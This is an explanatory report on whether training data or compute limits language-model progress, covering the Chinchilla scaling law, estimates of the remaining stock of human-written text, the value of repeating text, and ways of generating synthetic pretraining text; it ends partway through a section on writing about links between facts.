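# Synthetic data and whether data or compute limits AI progress

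## What does it mean for data or compute to limit AI progress?

Synthetic data is training data generated by a language model, a simulator or an ordinary program. Natural data comes from people or the physical world, such as web pages, books, recordings and readings from a robot's sensors. Developers built the early large language models mostly on natural text. Their compute, meaning the arithmetic done in training or running models, has since grown much faster than the supply of good writing. But compute can also generate text, so a developer short of data may be able to use compute to make more. How far compute can substitute for natural data affects how fast AI systems can improve and which companies and countries can build them.

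A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters, or weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, developers refine the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Post-training can include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers usually evaluate pretraining by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on.

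### The Chinchilla law

Loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, so researchers can fit a formula to many small training runs and use it to forecast a large one. Such a formula is a scaling law. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. The field calls it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

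L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. E is a floor on the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the words so far rarely settle what the next word will be, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. The second term is the penalty for a model too small to hold the patterns in the text, and the third is the penalty for too little text. The law assumes that the model is trained on every token once, in a single pass, or epoch.

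Training compute follows a simpler rule, C = 6ND, with C in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and 4 in the backward pass, when the algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights.

A fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with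 Gopher's 60.0%. The finding made text a much more pressing concern, because a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times the text under the newer advice, up from about three times under the older.

Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio D = 20N, so the cost rule becomes C = 120N², and a budget of 10^26 FLOP gives:

N = √(10^26 / 120) ≈ 0.91 trillion parameters

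D = 20N ≈ 18 trillion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues projected something close to this themselves: 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP for a model of one trillion parameters.

One of the three methods in the 2022 paper implied a much higher ratio, about 70 tokens per parameter, which would raise the requirement at 10^26 FLOP to about 34 trillion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The original estimate was higher because the fitting routine had stopped too early.

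Developers who expect heavy use of a model often deliberately train it on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio implies, because a small model trained for very long takes less compute to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 1,875. By the rule for estimating training compute, that Llama model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run with the same compute would have used about 1.5 trillion tokens instead of Llama's 15 trillion.

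### When an input binds

The binding constraint on a system is the input of which a little more, at its going cost, would improve the system most. The formula makes this concrete. Take text and compute as the two inputs and let model size follow from them, N = C/(6D). Then compare two developers who each have 10^26 FLOP, one with all the text that Chinchilla's ratio calls for and one with a tenth of it. The constants fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658) give these figures:

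| Text available | Loss | Cut in loss from doubling compute alone | Cut in loss from doubling text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 trillion tokens | 1.880 | 0.007 | none |
| 1.83 trillion tokens | 1.900 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

Compute limits the first developer, which has no use for more text because training on it would mean shrinking the model. The second developer uses the same compute to train a 9-trillion-parameter model on too little text, so doubling the text helps about three and a half times as much as doubling the compute. Data limits this developer unless the extra text costs more than three and a half times as much as the extra compute. The reductions in loss look small because the floor E makes up most of the loss. Both cases lie far outside the range of the original runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the third decimal place.

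The words "at its going cost" matter because running out of an input differs from having to pay more for it. If no more text exists at any price, the third term of the law cannot improve. If more is available at a higher price, the developer buys some, makes do with less than it wanted, and progresses more slowly. Lovelace and colleagues write that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck", but in the same passage they call raw text abundant and describe only text that passes strict quality filters as scarce. More of that filtered text is often for sale. In July 2026, Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* put AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, against tens of billions on compute.

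Inputs also differ in whether one can substitute for another. Under the Chinchilla law, text and compute can substitute for each other only over a short range. However large the developer with 1.83 trillion tokens makes its model, the loss will not fall below 1.885, which is worse than the 1.880 that the first developer reached with 10^26 FLOP. Past a certain point, a developer needs more of both inputs to keep lowering the loss.

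Generated data would loosen that tie, because it lets compute into the third term. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, write the law as:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D′ is the number of derived tokens, which come from repeating or paraphrasing the fresh text, and η is the value of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh one's. Compute replaces data token for token when η = 1, but when η = 0 the derived tokens add nothing and the original data limit remains. In their experiments, η started near 1 and fell as the amount of derived text increased.

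Producing derived text also takes compute. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds this compute to the 6ND rule. It counts 4 FLOP per token for each parameter of the rewriter, the model that restates existing documents, with 2 for reading the original and 2 for writing the new version. When the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes 10 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for a natural one. This assumes that the developer uses each rewrite in only one training run; reuse would spread the generation compute over several runs. Qin and colleagues leave generation out on the grounds that it can happen separately from training, so they understate the compute their paraphrases require.

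Researchers disagree on when to call a run "data-bound". Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, divide the available human text by the amount the Chinchilla law prescribes, and call a run data-bound if the ratio is below one. They expect a ratio of around 10% for the next generation of leading models, the same as for the second developer above. Qin and colleagues call a run data-bound only once more derived tokens have stopped helping. Until then they call it compute-bound, however little fresh text it has. A run can therefore be data-bound under the first definition and compute-bound under the second. The second definition fits the idea of a binding constraint better, since it depends on what more of each input would achieve. It also makes the answer depend on how good the derived data is.

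### Quantity, quality and coverage

So far "data" has meant a number of tokens. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on how fast AI could come to improve itself, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. Quantity is short when more of the same data is needed, such as more Wikipedia articles or more coding exercises at the present level of difficulty. Quality is short when the data demonstrates the right skills, but poorly; an expert's worked solution to a hard mathematics problem would help. Coverage is short when the data doesn't demonstrate a skill at all. Examples include how to operate factory machines and how to build a financial model step by step, where existing data shows only the finished models.

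The quantity of data is a variable in the Chinchilla law, but its quality and coverage are not. Quality affects the law's constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bi and colleagues that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The law reflects almost nothing about coverage, because the loss is usually averaged over held-out text from the same source as the training text. The loss can therefore keep falling while the model learns nothing about a subject that source doesn't cover, such as factories.

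The distinction matters because a remedy for one shortage may not help with another. A model that rewrites text can turn one web page into several, or make a clumsy explanation clear, but it can't restate a skill that nobody has written down. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the publication Transformer that AI research itself has this problem, because much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed said, training could begin only after months of recording.

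The law also covers only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of data, called environments, each of which combines a task, a setting to act in and a way to score the result. There can be too few environments, or they can be too easy or cover the wrong subjects, so all three shortages can occur here too, and counting tokens will not reveal them.

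### Compute as a data substitute

The idea that compute might substitute for data predates the worry about running out of text. In the late 2010s, many people thought data was the decisive input. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) quotes Kai-Fu Lee, who argued that once computing power and talent pass a certain threshold, the quantity of data determines how accurate an algorithm is. He saw this as an advantage for China.

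*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) argues, in a part titled "Computational Power as Data Substitute", that compute can sometimes replace collected data. Anyone can rent compute, but collecting and cleaning data for a particular task remains slow and expensive in many fields, and copyright or privacy law can make it harder. When computation can supply the experience a system learns from, developers face the known price of compute instead of these uncertain and sometimes absolute barriers.

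Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, saw simulation and self-play as two direct ways to substitute compute for data. In simulation, a virtual robot arm can practise on virtual objects far more often than a real arm can on real ones, because the real arm is limited by storage, maintenance and energy. In self-play, a system generates its own experience by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero had just reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi without the records of human games that its predecessors at Go had needed. In such cases, Hwang wrote, compute becomes "a primary rate limiter of progress". A third approach, automating the design of learning systems, helped only indirectly, by reducing the data that a task requires.

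Hwang acknowledged that a system trained in simulation learns the wrong lessons unless the simulation represents the problem realistically. A robot's motion is easier to simulate than the behaviour of a crowd or an ecosystem, where the underlying forces are poorly understood. Self-play works only where competition between agents produces the experience the task requires. Hwang therefore expected automation to advance unevenly across fields, and allowed that better ways of learning from few examples might one day make compute matter less.

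Neither simulation nor self-play produces the ordinary prose used in pretraining. Tucker and colleagues offered a more general way to think about the exchange. If f(d) is the performance a system reaches with an amount d of real data, adding simulated data gives f(d + c), where c is the amount of real data that the simulated data is worth. Since returns to data eventually diminish, the same c improves performance less for a developer who already has a lot of data. They left the size of c open. It can now be measured for language models that write training text, and η is one such measurement.

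The claim to test is that synthetic data changes the limit on progress in a given field from data to compute if four conditions hold. A computation must be able to generate data that teaches a model something it has not yet learned. A source document or a reliable check must keep errors out of that data. Adding more of the data must keep helping until the shortage is filled. Finally, producing it must cost less than gathering natural data that would have the same effect.

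## How much human-written text is left, and how far can it be reused?

The most widely cited estimate of the supply of human text comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would be using all the high-quality text by 2024. A 2024 revision moved the date to 2028. Epoch AI now estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

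### Counting the public text

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so the researchers used Google's index as a stand-in. They chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large collection of clean web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that draws each value from its plausible range gives a median of 510 trillion.

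Much of the web text in this raw total is too poor to help a model. From published filtering experiments, the researchers judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the usable amount by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. Using 20% and a factor of four gives about 400 trillion tokens, close to the published figure.

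The 300 trillion token estimate therefore already includes repetition. Without repetition, it is 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. A developer who plans to collect 300 trillion tokens and train on them four times is counting the repetition twice.

Two adjustments explain most of the change from the first forecast. In 2022 the researchers counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can be better training data than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that repeating text does little harm at first, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The web had hardly grown. How much text is usable depends heavily on training methods, so the estimate could change again as they do.

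### When developers would use it up

Villalobos and colleagues estimated future demand for training text by averaging two projections. One starts from training sets of roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and extends their historical growth of about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and applies Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The stock of text grows by at most 10% a year, so demand soon catches up with it. The median date for this is 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032.

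The size of the model that would use the whole stock follows from the same ratio:

N = 300 trillion / 20 = 15 trillion parameters

C = 6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure, about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, because they estimate that the stock will be around 400 trillion tokens by the time demand reaches it. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the compute used for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run 54 times larger would come two and a half years after Grok 4, which was released in July 2025, so this simpler calculation also points to early 2028.

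The date when training runs would use up the stock of human-written text is less uncertain than the size of the stock. Training compute rises with the square of the amount of text, so 100 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 1,000 trillion would be enough for one of 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would take less than three years to go from the smaller run to the larger one.

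Developers prefer small models that are cheap to run, and training these on more text brings the date forward. Training on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and Epoch AI projects full use by 2027 in that case. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, the projected date was 2025. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained at close to that ratio, but developers train their largest models much nearer the optimum, and no developer disclosed a training set close to 300 trillion tokens in 2025.

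The largest disclosed sets are about a tenth of that size. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from an Epoch AI table, and the two for 2026 come from the developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 (includes images and video) | 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 |
| GLM 4.5 | 2025 | 23 |
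| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 |

Token counts are only roughly comparable, partly because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ in how much text they put in each token. Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other common tokenizers. Epoch's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. This gap is so odd that the 150 trillion is probably an estimate rather than a number OpenAI disclosed.

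If training sets had kept growing at the historical rate, the largest would have gone from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025 to about 86 trillion a year later. The largest set disclosed in 2026 has only 33 trillion. This may mean that good text is already getting harder to find, or only that the companies with the biggest training runs don't publish their dataset sizes. Villalobos and colleagues could find no size for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. If growth resumed at the historical rate from 33 trillion tokens, the largest set would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028.

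The margin is smaller when measured against distinct text, since DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens equal between a third and just over half of the 60 to 100 trillion, although a training set can also include repeated and generated text. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token. Counting only those, training took about 10^25 FLOP, for which Chinchilla's ratio implies about 6 trillion tokens, far fewer than the model used. The comparison is loose because the ratio comes from models that use all their parameters on every token, but it suggests that developers can run short of text well before their compute reaches 10^28 FLOP.

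Even after a training run has used all the available text, developers could still make progress by training larger models on the same text. Using a simple calculation based on the Chinchilla scaling law, Epoch AI estimates that this could provide the equivalent of up to about a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

### Data outside the public web

Search engines cannot reach most of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. These are guesses to the nearest factor of ten. For the platforms, they estimated the text on a few large sites and scaled up by each site's share of web traffic. Scaling up from Reddit gives a total of 140 trillion tokens, while scaling up from Facebook gives 3,000 trillion. Even if all of this text were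 usable, it would delay the date when training text runs out by only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year.

Most private text probably isn't usable. People wrote their messages without expecting a company to train on them, and Villalobos and colleagues call such training a grave violation of privacy that would probably face legal challenges. Social media posts are also probably worse training text than web pages, and they are divided among competing companies, so no single training run could use them all. Access to the public web is narrowing too, as more sites block crawlers or charge for licences. The estimate excludes companies' internal documents, which may matter more for their coverage than their volume, since they can record work that no public page describes.

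Images would supply about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, if an image or a second of video is worth 30 tokens of text. Speech runs to at most four or five tokens a second, so if it is most of what is useful in a video, the total for video falls to about 200 trillion. The value of video for language models therefore depends on how much they can learn from the pictures. Astronomy and genomics produce far more data than either images or video, perhaps 10^18 tokens, but most of it is repetitive and noisy, and nobody knows how much a language model could learn from it.

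People's use of AI systems is another source of data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, but that counts only the models' output. Users contribute their messages and the results of trying the models' suggestions in the real world. Villalobos and colleagues don't estimate how much data this amounts to, but they think models will need to learn from such interactions, or from experiments, to surpass what people know about the world.

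A developer could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is thousands of dollars per million tokens, far too much for general pretraining.

### Training on the same text again

Training on the same text more than once is the simplest way to substitute compute for data. A second pass takes as much compute as the first but requires no new text.

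Muennighoff and colleagues measured its value in 2023, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. For the same compute, up to four passes over a dataset gave almost the same loss as a single pass over four times as much fresh text. A developer could therefore lose three quarters of its text at little cost. Further passes were worth less and less, which they described with a formula for the amount of fresh text, F, that would have the same effect:

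F = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R\* a constant fitted to the runs. With R\* at 15, close to the value they found, the formula gives:

| Passes | Equivalent fresh text, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

R\* is the largest amount of fresh text that reuse can substitute for, as a multiple of the original text. Villalobos and colleagues used a maximum of five in their forecast because developers typically make one to four passes over the text, and getting near fifteen would take dozens.

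Another pass over the same text can make a model worse, which this formula doesn't allow for. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize details that don't carry over to new text, which is called overfitting, and its loss on new text rises. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) points out that Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and left most of those runs out when they fitted the formula.

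Kim and colleagues studied how a developer with a fixed stock of text and unlimited compute should train a model. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a 300-million-parameter model eventually got worse with more passes over the text, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter model however many passes they chose.

Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that makes memorizing harder by pulling every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. The best model under ordinary settings had a loss of 3.75.

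The second remedy was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each from a different random start and in a different order. Together, three 300-million-parameter models did better than the loss of 3.43 that a single model could reach at any size. One explanation is that text contains many overlapping clues to what comes next. A single model tends to rely on a few of them, and separately trained models rely on different ones.

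With strong weight decay alone, Kim and colleagues' largest model matched what the ordinary method would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. An ensemble of five such models matched 3.75 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The gains stayed about the same up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tried, but DeepSeek's training set is about 20,000 times larger.

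The saving also takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, in line with the settings that worked best for ensembles, training them would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. That is about ten thousand times the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP needed for a single pass over the same tokens at Chinchilla's ratio.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They had an ensemble of eight models write text without any prompt, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new model on the mixture. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that smaller size. Even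 when the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student, the student outperformed it. The generated text was synthetic data, made using only the original text and compute.

Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models, trained on only 4 billion tokens of a 73-billion-token dataset, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full dataset with its creators' settings averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the ensemble also benefited from updating the weights after smaller batches of text, which has little to do with reuse. That change accounted for about 4 of the 10 points the ensemble gained over the default method, and the model trained on the full dataset didn't have it, so the saving from reuse alone must be smaller.

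### When another pass does harm

Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm from overfitting directly. They trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters on between 50 million and 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their law, repeated text counts as fresh and a separate penalty grows with each pass:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The last term is the penalty, with P fitted to the runs. The penalty rises with the number of parameters per distinct token, so it is largest for a large model trained on a small body of text. In the best-fitting version, each extra pass also adds more to the penalty than the one before.

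This changes how a developer should use compute when text is scarce. Beyond a certain compute budget, more passes over the same text make the model worse, and it is better to train a larger model with fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla law, with repeats counted as fresh text, the best choice is a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes. Under the 2023 formula, it is 950 million parameters and seven passes. Under their own formula, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted new text best of the three.

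Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 formula, some of which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and fit the 2023 runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted those constants to the 2023 runs, the two analyses agreed.

Like Kim and colleagues, they found that strong weight decay helps: ten times the usual amount cut the penalty by about 70%. It makes a model slightly worse when text is plentiful, so it is worth using only when repetition is heavy. With 250 million distinct tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP made the model slightly worse under the usual weight decay but clearly better under strong weight decay. These runs were all far smaller than those of leading models, and the exponents may not hold at that scale.

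Both studies treat the amount of text as fixed, but developers who can buy more have to weigh its price against the cost of another pass over the text they already have. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) includes that price in a scaling law and finds that as data gets more expensive, the best plan uses less text and more passes.

Generated text has to beat repetition, which any developer can use. The earlier developer with 10^26 FLOP and 1.83 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text it needs, reached a loss of 1.900 after one pass, compared with 1.880 with enough text. Under the 2023 formula, ten passes with a model of 0.91 trillion parameters are equivalent to 14 trillion fresh tokens and lower the loss to 1.883. This estimate is optimistic because the formula leaves out overfitting. In small models with a tenth of the text they needed, Yu and Xiong found that the gains from repetition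 levelled off and more repetition then did harm, while rewriting the same documents kept helping. This suggests that generated text could beat repetition, but the fair comparison is with repetition under strong weight decay, which works much better than repetition with ordinary settings. Generated text has more potential to help when the shortage is worse. If the developer had only a hundredth of the text it needs, no number of passes would be equivalent to more than 2.9 trillion fresh tokens, and it needs 18.3 trillion.

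## How is synthetic training text made?

Methods for making synthetic text differ mainly in where the content comes from. A language model can write from memory, given little more than a topic, or it can restate the information in an existing document in another form. Developers first had models write from memory, but most now start from documents, which costs less and keeps more of the web's variety.

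### Writing from a prompt

A developer can have a model write without a source document by giving it a topic, a type of reader and a format, such as a textbook chapter, an exercise or a story. In 2023, Eldan and Li created the TinyStories dataset by having GPT-4 write simple children's stories around chosen words. Very small models trained on these stories learned to write fluently.

Microsoft's phi models applied the idea to programming and then to general knowledge. Phi-1 (2023), with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, matching models ten times its size. Most of its training set was web code that a filter had picked for its teaching value, and the rest was generated textbooks and exercises, though Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026), in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, describes the set as about 7 billion tokens of synthetic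 textbooks. By Phi-4 (2024), which has 14 billion parameters, about 400 billion generated tokens supplied 40% of the training mix. Microsoft had also begun to generate text from existing material. For some of the programming data, a model read real code and wrote the task that the code would solve, and Microsoft kept only the pairs that matched.

When a model writes from memory, natural text enters only through the prompts. Cosmopedia, an open dataset from 2024 that imitated the phi data, took its topics from educational sources and groups of web pages. Mixtral 8x7B then wrote about 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories. Mixtral supplied everything beyond the topics, so the text also reflects the model's errors and gaps. Tramel adds that nobody can list everything a model should know, so prompts will always miss subjects that people later ask about.

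*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, tested how much synthetic data benefits from the generator's own knowledge. Each run trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. The model averaged 47.1% on 14 tests when half the tokens came from Cosmopedia and half from filtered web pages. It averaged 46.7% when summaries of the web pages, generated with a one-paragraph prompt, replaced Cosmopedia, and 45.5% when it trained on the web pages alone, seeing them twice. A smaller generator simply told to summarize therefore did nearly as well as a larger one writing textbooks.

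### Rewriting web documents

In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues introduced the now-dominant approach. They cut web pages into passages of up to 300 tokens and had Mistral 7B, a small open model, rewrite each passage in simple language, in the style of Wikipedia, in dense scholarly prose, or as questions and answers. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a mixture of originals and rewrites. According to Tramel, 85 billion rewritten tokens trained models about as well as 300 billion tokens of web text alone. *Rephrasing the Web* attributes the gain to cleaner writing and to styles closer to those of the tests.

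Suppose a web page contains this paragraph:

In Toronto in 1921, Frederick Banting and Charles Best extracted insulin from dogs' pancreases. On 11 January 1922, doctors injected an extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old with diabetes, but impurities caused an allergic reaction. After James Collip purified the extract, injections resumed on 23 January, and Thompson's blood sugar fell.

A rewriter could turn it into any of these:

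| Instruction | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Working in Toronto in 1921, Banting and Best obtained insulin from dog pancreases. Their first teenage patient reacted badly to impurities in January 1922, but improved once Collip had purified the extract. |
| Question and answer | Why did Leonard Thompson react badly to his first injection? The extract contained impurities. |
| Word problem | Thompson had injections on 11 January and again from 23 January. How many days passed between the two dates? 23 − 11 = 12 days. |

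The choice of instruction matters a great deal. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen instructions on the same source pages in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. Hugging Face's *The Synthetic Data Playbook*, a longer web version of the work, reports 90 experiments and more than a trillion generated tokens in total. Each run below trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The scores are averages over 12 tests, out of 100.

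| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages alone | 11.8 |
| With summaries | 13.0 |
| With Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.1 |
| DCLM, a better filtered web dataset, alone | 13.8 |
| With tutorials | 14.3 |
| With lists of frequent questions | 14.5 |
| With varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| With tables and a question about each | 14.8 |
| With mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

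Summaries and paraphrases were better training text than the pages they came from, but choosing better pages would have helped more. Only instructions that imposed a new structure produced text that clearly beat the best web data. Niklaus and colleagues used four of these instructions to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. A model trained on a mix of FinePhrase's tables and web text scored 17.2.

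Some of this gain probably comes from practice with the test format. Tables raised the score on SQuAD, a test of questions about a passage, by 18.7 points, which alone raised the 12-test average by 1.6 points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the natural continuation of an everyday scene, the score fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding original web text reverses much of this loss. A model trained on tutorials alone scored 12.3, below one trained on DCLM, but a model trained on tutorials mixed with web pages scored 14.3.

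DatologyAI's headline result is larger. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens with BeyondWeb data averaged 63.7%, compared with 56.6% for RedPajama, an ordinary web dataset. This gap overstates the effect of rewriting, because BeyondWeb started from carefully selected pages and RedPajama was only lightly filtered. BeyondWeb's lead was 2.6 points over a mixture containing Nvidia's rewrites of high-quality pages.

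A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* is closer to the choice facing a developer short of text, who can either repeat pages or rewrite them. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw 10 billion tokens of good web pages twice averaged 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with rewrites of the same pages raised the average to 49.2%, above the 46.2% from 20 billion tokens of fresh text. The rewriter may have added knowledge from its own much larger training set, so some of the gain may not have come from the 10 billion tokens.

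Rewriting may add nothing where natural text is plentiful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared three datasets for training an 8-billion-parameter model on a further 10 billion tokens after its main training. The model's average score was 44.0% with web pages, 44.1% with Nvidia's question-and-answer rewrites, and 43.9% with a mix of both. The developers chose the web pages, which did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

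Variety in synthetic text seems to matter more than polish. Niklaus and colleagues had two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, turn pages into word problems. All of Qwen's sampled outputs had a problem and a solution, but 115 out of 1,000 opened with identical text. Only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better. Using a larger generator didn't help. Training on word problems from Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave a score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for the 27-billion-parameter version. According to Tramel, the Chinese company Moonshot found while developing its Kimi K2 model that ten different rewrites of a text, each seen once, taught at least as much as one rewrite seen ten times.

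Rewriting can also produce text in languages where natural data is scarce. For its *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) models, Nvidia translated English web pages into twelve Indian languages. A checking step scored each translation, a model revised the failures, and Nvidia discarded those that failed again. People reviewed only a sample. A model can also translate a Python program into C++, and the developer can run both to check that they produce the same output.

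Private text is another possible source. Hugging Face describes a 2025 method called Generative Data Refinement, in which a model rewrites emails, messages or company code to remove personal details and abusive language while keeping the rest. If the method proved reliable, developers could train on some of this text, though they might still need consent even with names removed.

### Writing about the links between facts

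A fact that appears once in a small collection is hard for a model to learn, and paraphrasing it soon stops helping. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) instead generated text about how the facts relate. Their method, EntiGraph, first has a generator list the people, places and ideas in a document. The generator then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes about the connection between them. The method keeps all the output and relies on including the source in every prompt to guard against invented facts.

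From the insulin paragraph, the list might include Banting, Best, Collip, Thompson and insulin. For Collip and Thompson, the generator could write:

Thompson's recovery depended on Collip's work as well as on the discovery of insulin. The first extract harmed him because it was impure, and his blood sugar fell only after Collip purified it.

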